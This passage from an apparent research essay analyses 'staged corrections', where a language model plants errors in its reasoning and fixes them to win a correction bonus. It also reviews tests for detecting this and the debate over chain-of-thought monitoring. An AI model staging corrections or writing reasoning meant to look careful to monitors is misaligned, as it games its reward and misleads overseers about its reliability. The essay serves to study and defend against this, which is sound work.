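A lower staging rate would change the result most. If the better model staged corrections on about 2% of its clean problems, the staged share would stay at 40%. That could happen because training has few sequences of error and repair to reinforce when a policy rarely errs. If the model instead caught every real error, 66% of its visible corrections would still be staged. The 10% staging rate is only a placeholder, since nobody seems to have published a rate for any model. The true rate may be close to 0 for a model whose training never rewarded staging.

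The same calculation suggests trusting corrections more on hard problems. If the original model makes real errors on half the problems in a hard set, it catches 30 of them per 100 problems and stages another 5 errors, so 14% of its corrections are staged. On an easy set where it makes one real error per 100 problems, 94% of its corrections are staged.

### What a correction is supposed to show

An overseer might take a correction as a sign that the final answer is right, that the model checks its work, that it would report a mistake nobody else could see, or that its reasoning can be monitored. Staging affects these conclusions very differently.

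An overseer may have no reason to trust the final answer less after seeing a correction. In the example, every answer with a visible correction is right, while 8 of the original model's 80 other answers are wrong. A planted error is even weak evidence that the final answer is right, because the model plants errors on problems it can solve. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because real corrections sometimes fail or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

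The conclusion that the model checks its work is weakened more. It is still true, but the model's record exaggerates how well it checks. An overseer who grades the final answers sees 20 corrections and 8 wrong answers from the original model, and infers that it catches 20 errors out of 28, or 71%. The same calculation gives 86% for the better model. The overseer would think that checking had improved, when both models catch 60% of their real errors.

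A visible correction is very weak evidence of whether a model would report a mistake nobody else could see. Suppose an agent accidentally deletes a file during a long job and no log records it. Reporting the deletion might lower the agent's reward, whereas staging a correction raises it. A model that would hide the deletion could stage just as many corrections as one that would report it, so those corrections should not change the overseer's view of which the model would do. Even a genuine correction in arithmetic is weak evidence of candour, because the model has to fix the error to get the answer right. Staging therefore only slightly weakens the inference from corrections to candour, which had little support to begin with. Cases where the model loses something by admitting a mistake would provide better evidence.

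Whether a staged correction undermines monitoring depends on why the model writes out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish hard tasks, where a model needs the text as working memory, from tasks where it only tends to write its reasoning out. If a model plants an error in an easy sum, that shows that reasoning it didn't need to write can mislead, but not that it could plan a long cyberattack without writing any of the plan down. An overseer who finds staged corrections should therefore lose more confidence in monitoring on easy tasks than on hard ones.

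### Switching revision off

The most direct check, borrowed from the SCoRe experiment outlined earlier, compares first attempts under an instruction that allows revision and one that doesn't. In the example, the original model gets 80 first answers right when it can't revise and 72 when it can, so 8 of its corrections are staged. The better model gets 95 and 85.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 450 questions per instruction for the original model and about 150 for the better one. So if the staging rate holds steady, the check needs fewer questions as corrections become less trustworthy.

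Kang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They stopped models once a few candidate answers had appeared, which cut reasoning tokens by 24.5% and accuracy by at most 2.9%. But they didn't tell the models in advance, so the result shows how much later reflection adds but can't show whether a model makes more errors because it expects to revise.

The check misses a model that has merely become careless. Detecting carelessness requires a copy of the model trained without the correction bonus, which an outside overseer will rarely have. A model may also deliberately make an error and fix it in its reasoning before its first answer, where neither instruction separates the error from the correction.

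### Planting the errors oneself

A tester can also insert an error into the model's text. The model can't have staged that error, so its recovery rate measures real skill. If inserted errors were as hard to catch as natural ones, both models in the example would catch about 60%, which would show that the 71% and 86% are inflated.

Several groups have built benchmarks that insert errors into a model's reasoning and test whether it recovers. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model introduce an error such as a misplaced decimal point, and let the original model finish. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 89.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 96.4% without the inserted error. The score of Command R7B, a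 much smaller model, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

*Self-Correction Bench* puts the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and measures

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 65%. *Self-Correction Bench* found an average blind spot of 64.5% over 14 models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models could often fix errors they would otherwise have left alone.

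Newer reasoning models do better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interfered with the reasoning of nine open models at five points. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and unrelated text, then sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases the models nearly always recovered, though early interference did more harm and some kinds of interference more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Expressing doubt seemed to help, since phrases like "let me check" became rarer and accuracy fell when they paraphrased the reasoning without adding any error.

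A major limitation of these tests is that inserted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Silver and colleagues warn that errors written by another model could make recovery "artificially simple". Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, whereas natural errors occur mostly on problems that are hard for the model. *Self-Correction Bench* showed models their own uncorrected natural errors as if a user had made them, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

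In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K questions. In 55% to 78% of cases, the model left the error uncorrected throughout its visible reasoning but still gave the right answer. Without inserted errors, the same models sometimes reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning, and by the paper's figures they then gave the right answer only 7% to 11% of the time. A tester who measured only recovery from inserted errors would greatly overestimate how often these models recover from their own errors.

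The pattern of silent recoveries persisted when the researchers used new questions, which suggests that the models had not just memorised the answers to a public benchmark. Some recoveries also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were probably not always ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem afresh.

Silent recovery also complicates the scoring. The R1 models corrected the inserted error in their text less than 6% of the time, so a tester who counts written corrections would conclude that they hardly check anything, the opposite of what counting right answers would suggest. The smaller Qwen3-4B wrote corrections in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on harder problems.

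A low score can also have several causes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) finds that models from four families mainly fail to notice their errors, but solve fewer than 40% of problems even when shown where the error is. The style of the text also affects the score. In the study by Silver and colleagues, the reasoning model QwQ solved 66.4% of GSM8K problems when the error followed its own opening, and 24.0% when the opening came from another model.

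Most importantly for staging, these benchmarks measure whether a model can catch errors, not whether it plants them. A correction bonus gives a model practice at fixing errors, so a model that stages corrections might do very well on all of them.

An overseer who relies on a grading model should test the grader in a similar way. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) takes 720 solutions and corrupts the reasoning and the final answer separately. One version removes the last quarter of the reasoning but keeps the right answer, so a grader can reject the solution only by assessing the reasoning. Another replaces the right answer everywhere with the same wrong number, which tests whether the grader rewards text merely for being consistent. A grader that fails such tests can't distinguish a sound repair from one that only reads well.

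### Looking for repairs that are too easy

Planted errors should be easy to fix, so a strong model whose repaired errors are all trivial deserves suspicion. A strong model's natural errors may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction, while weaker models make shallow ones. If so, a strong model that repeatedly writes the wrong remainder in a division problem and fixes it in the next line is making errors more typical of a weaker model.

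The proposal is still a hypothesis, and the check is subject to selection bias because the overseer sees only the errors that the model repaired, which tend to be the easy ones in any model. To avoid mistaking easy errors for staged ones, a tester could collect repaired errors from a comparable model that never received a correction bonus, then give both sets to a third model and compare how often it fixes the errors in each. This comparison would still miss a model that planted errors as hard to fix as natural ones.

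### Cutting the trace

Stopping the model before it writes the correction shows whether it needs that correction to reach the right answer. In the remainder problem, the tester would cut the text after "leaves a remainder of 1" and demand an answer. If the model answers 3, it didn't need to write the correction, as the silent recoveries suggest can happen. If it answers 1, the written correction probably matters. But the model could answer 1 whether the slip was real or planted, because it reads its own earlier text and a wrong number there can mislead it.

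Cutting just before the slip is more informative. If the tester samples 100 continuations from that point and 99 of them reach 3 without a slip, the model could clearly have avoided the error. But an accidental slip that happens once in 100 runs would produce the same result, so the tester has to repeat this over many corrections and compare the slip rate with that of a model trained without the bonus.

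The choice of problems also matters, because *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that task difficulty affects whether the reasoning text influences the answer. A tester who cuts traces only on easy problems may wrongly dismiss corrections on hard ones.

### Reading the activations

Probes use a model's activations instead of its text. Phan and colleagues trained one to distinguish ordinary solutions from those in which the model had silently recovered from an inserted error. The probe was nearly perfect, though it used only the activations while the model wrote its final answer, which was right in both cases. The researchers also changed models' activations along the direction that separates the two groups. Adding this direction made models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. The activations therefore seem to contain a usable sign that the model has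 noticed an error.

That sign might not distinguish a staged correction from a genuine one, because once a model has written a planted error, it may register that error like any other. Training a probe to detect staging itself would require examples that researchers know to be staged, and these would probably have to come from a model deliberately trained to produce them. A probe for the right answer would again miss carelessness.

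Zhou and Tao's results give developers a reason to keep at least one check out of the reward, whichever checks they use.

### Is visible reasoning evidence at all?

A developer might hope to avoid the effort of these checks by keeping graders away from the reasoning and then trusting what it contains. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made the best-known case for monitoring such reasoning in July 2025. They argue that when training rewards only outcomes, the visible reasoning is under little pressure to look good. It can therefore contain things that training would penalise in the output, such as an intention to cheat, and models that misbehave often state what they are doing.

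They present monitoring as an addition to other safety methods, and they warn that harmless-looking text isn't strong evidence of safety when a model could do the harmful reasoning in its activations. They also think a developer might reasonably grade a model's reasoning if doing so made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

The later paper *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes how much is still needed before visible reasoning could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. They would also have to keep that reasoning readable, or train another model to translate it.

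Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue instead that nobody should read this text as a report of thought. They call it "intermediate tokens" and hold that users can't reliably infer how the model reached its answer from the text's resemblance to human working. Words like "aha" and "wait" may simply imitate human writing in the training data.

For their main evidence, the researchers trained transformers on mazes together with the steps of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, so that a program could check every step the models wrote. Valid steps and correct paths were only loosely correlated. Other models, trained on steps from the wrong mazes, found correct paths as often or more often. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed matching and mismatched steps. The mismatched steps seem to have helped the models without describing a valid route to the answer.

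In the group's tests with people, users who could not verify an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong, if they saw the reasoning or a summary of it. This matters for staged corrections, which may look careful to such users. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the solution. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) applies the same view to the proposal by Korbak and colleagues, and argues that it is "unwise to depend on the intermediate tokens" for safety monitoring in critical settings until better evidence links them to the model's computation.

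Much of this dispute comes from people using the text for different purposes. Text read as a report of the model's thought has to be true, but a monitor needs only a reliable association between the text and what the model does. Flagging "Let's hack" is therefore useful if models that write it usually go on to cheat, even if the words play no part in the computation. The maze results are good evidence against assuming that the text is a true report. They are weaker evidence on whether such associations hold in large models, which learned ordinary language before anyone trained them to reason.

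Kambhampati and colleagues also go too far when they argue that an "aha" can't mark a change inside the model because only one word of context separates the model before it from the model after it. The activations change as the text grows, and Boppana and colleagues found a link between backtracking and doubt, which suggests that such words carry some information, though not enough to interpret a single "wait".

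Li and colleagues found that reasoning text improved accuracy most on the tasks where its timing least matched that of the model's internal answer, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. This complicates Korbak and colleagues' expectation that visible reasoning will be most informative where the model needs it most. One planning benchmark accounts for much of the correlation, and a monitor can catch a stated plan to cheat without knowing when the model settled on its answer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning text is an accurate record just because the model needs it.

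Checking the solution, as Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, works well for an overseer who only wants a right answer. But an overseer who wants to know whether a model would admit a hidden mistake has no solution to check. If that overseer ignored the model's reasoning, they would miss confessions of cheating that nobody had rewarded the model for writing.

An overseer can use such confessions without trusting corrections. If a model writes that it will tamper with the tests, training probably did not reward the statement, so it is unlikely to have produced it. A neat correction makes the model look careful, which some graders reward. It therefore makes sense to let visible reasoning raise suspicion readily, but to let a visible correction lower it only when the overseer knows that training did not reward showing corrections, or when a check outside the text supports the correction.
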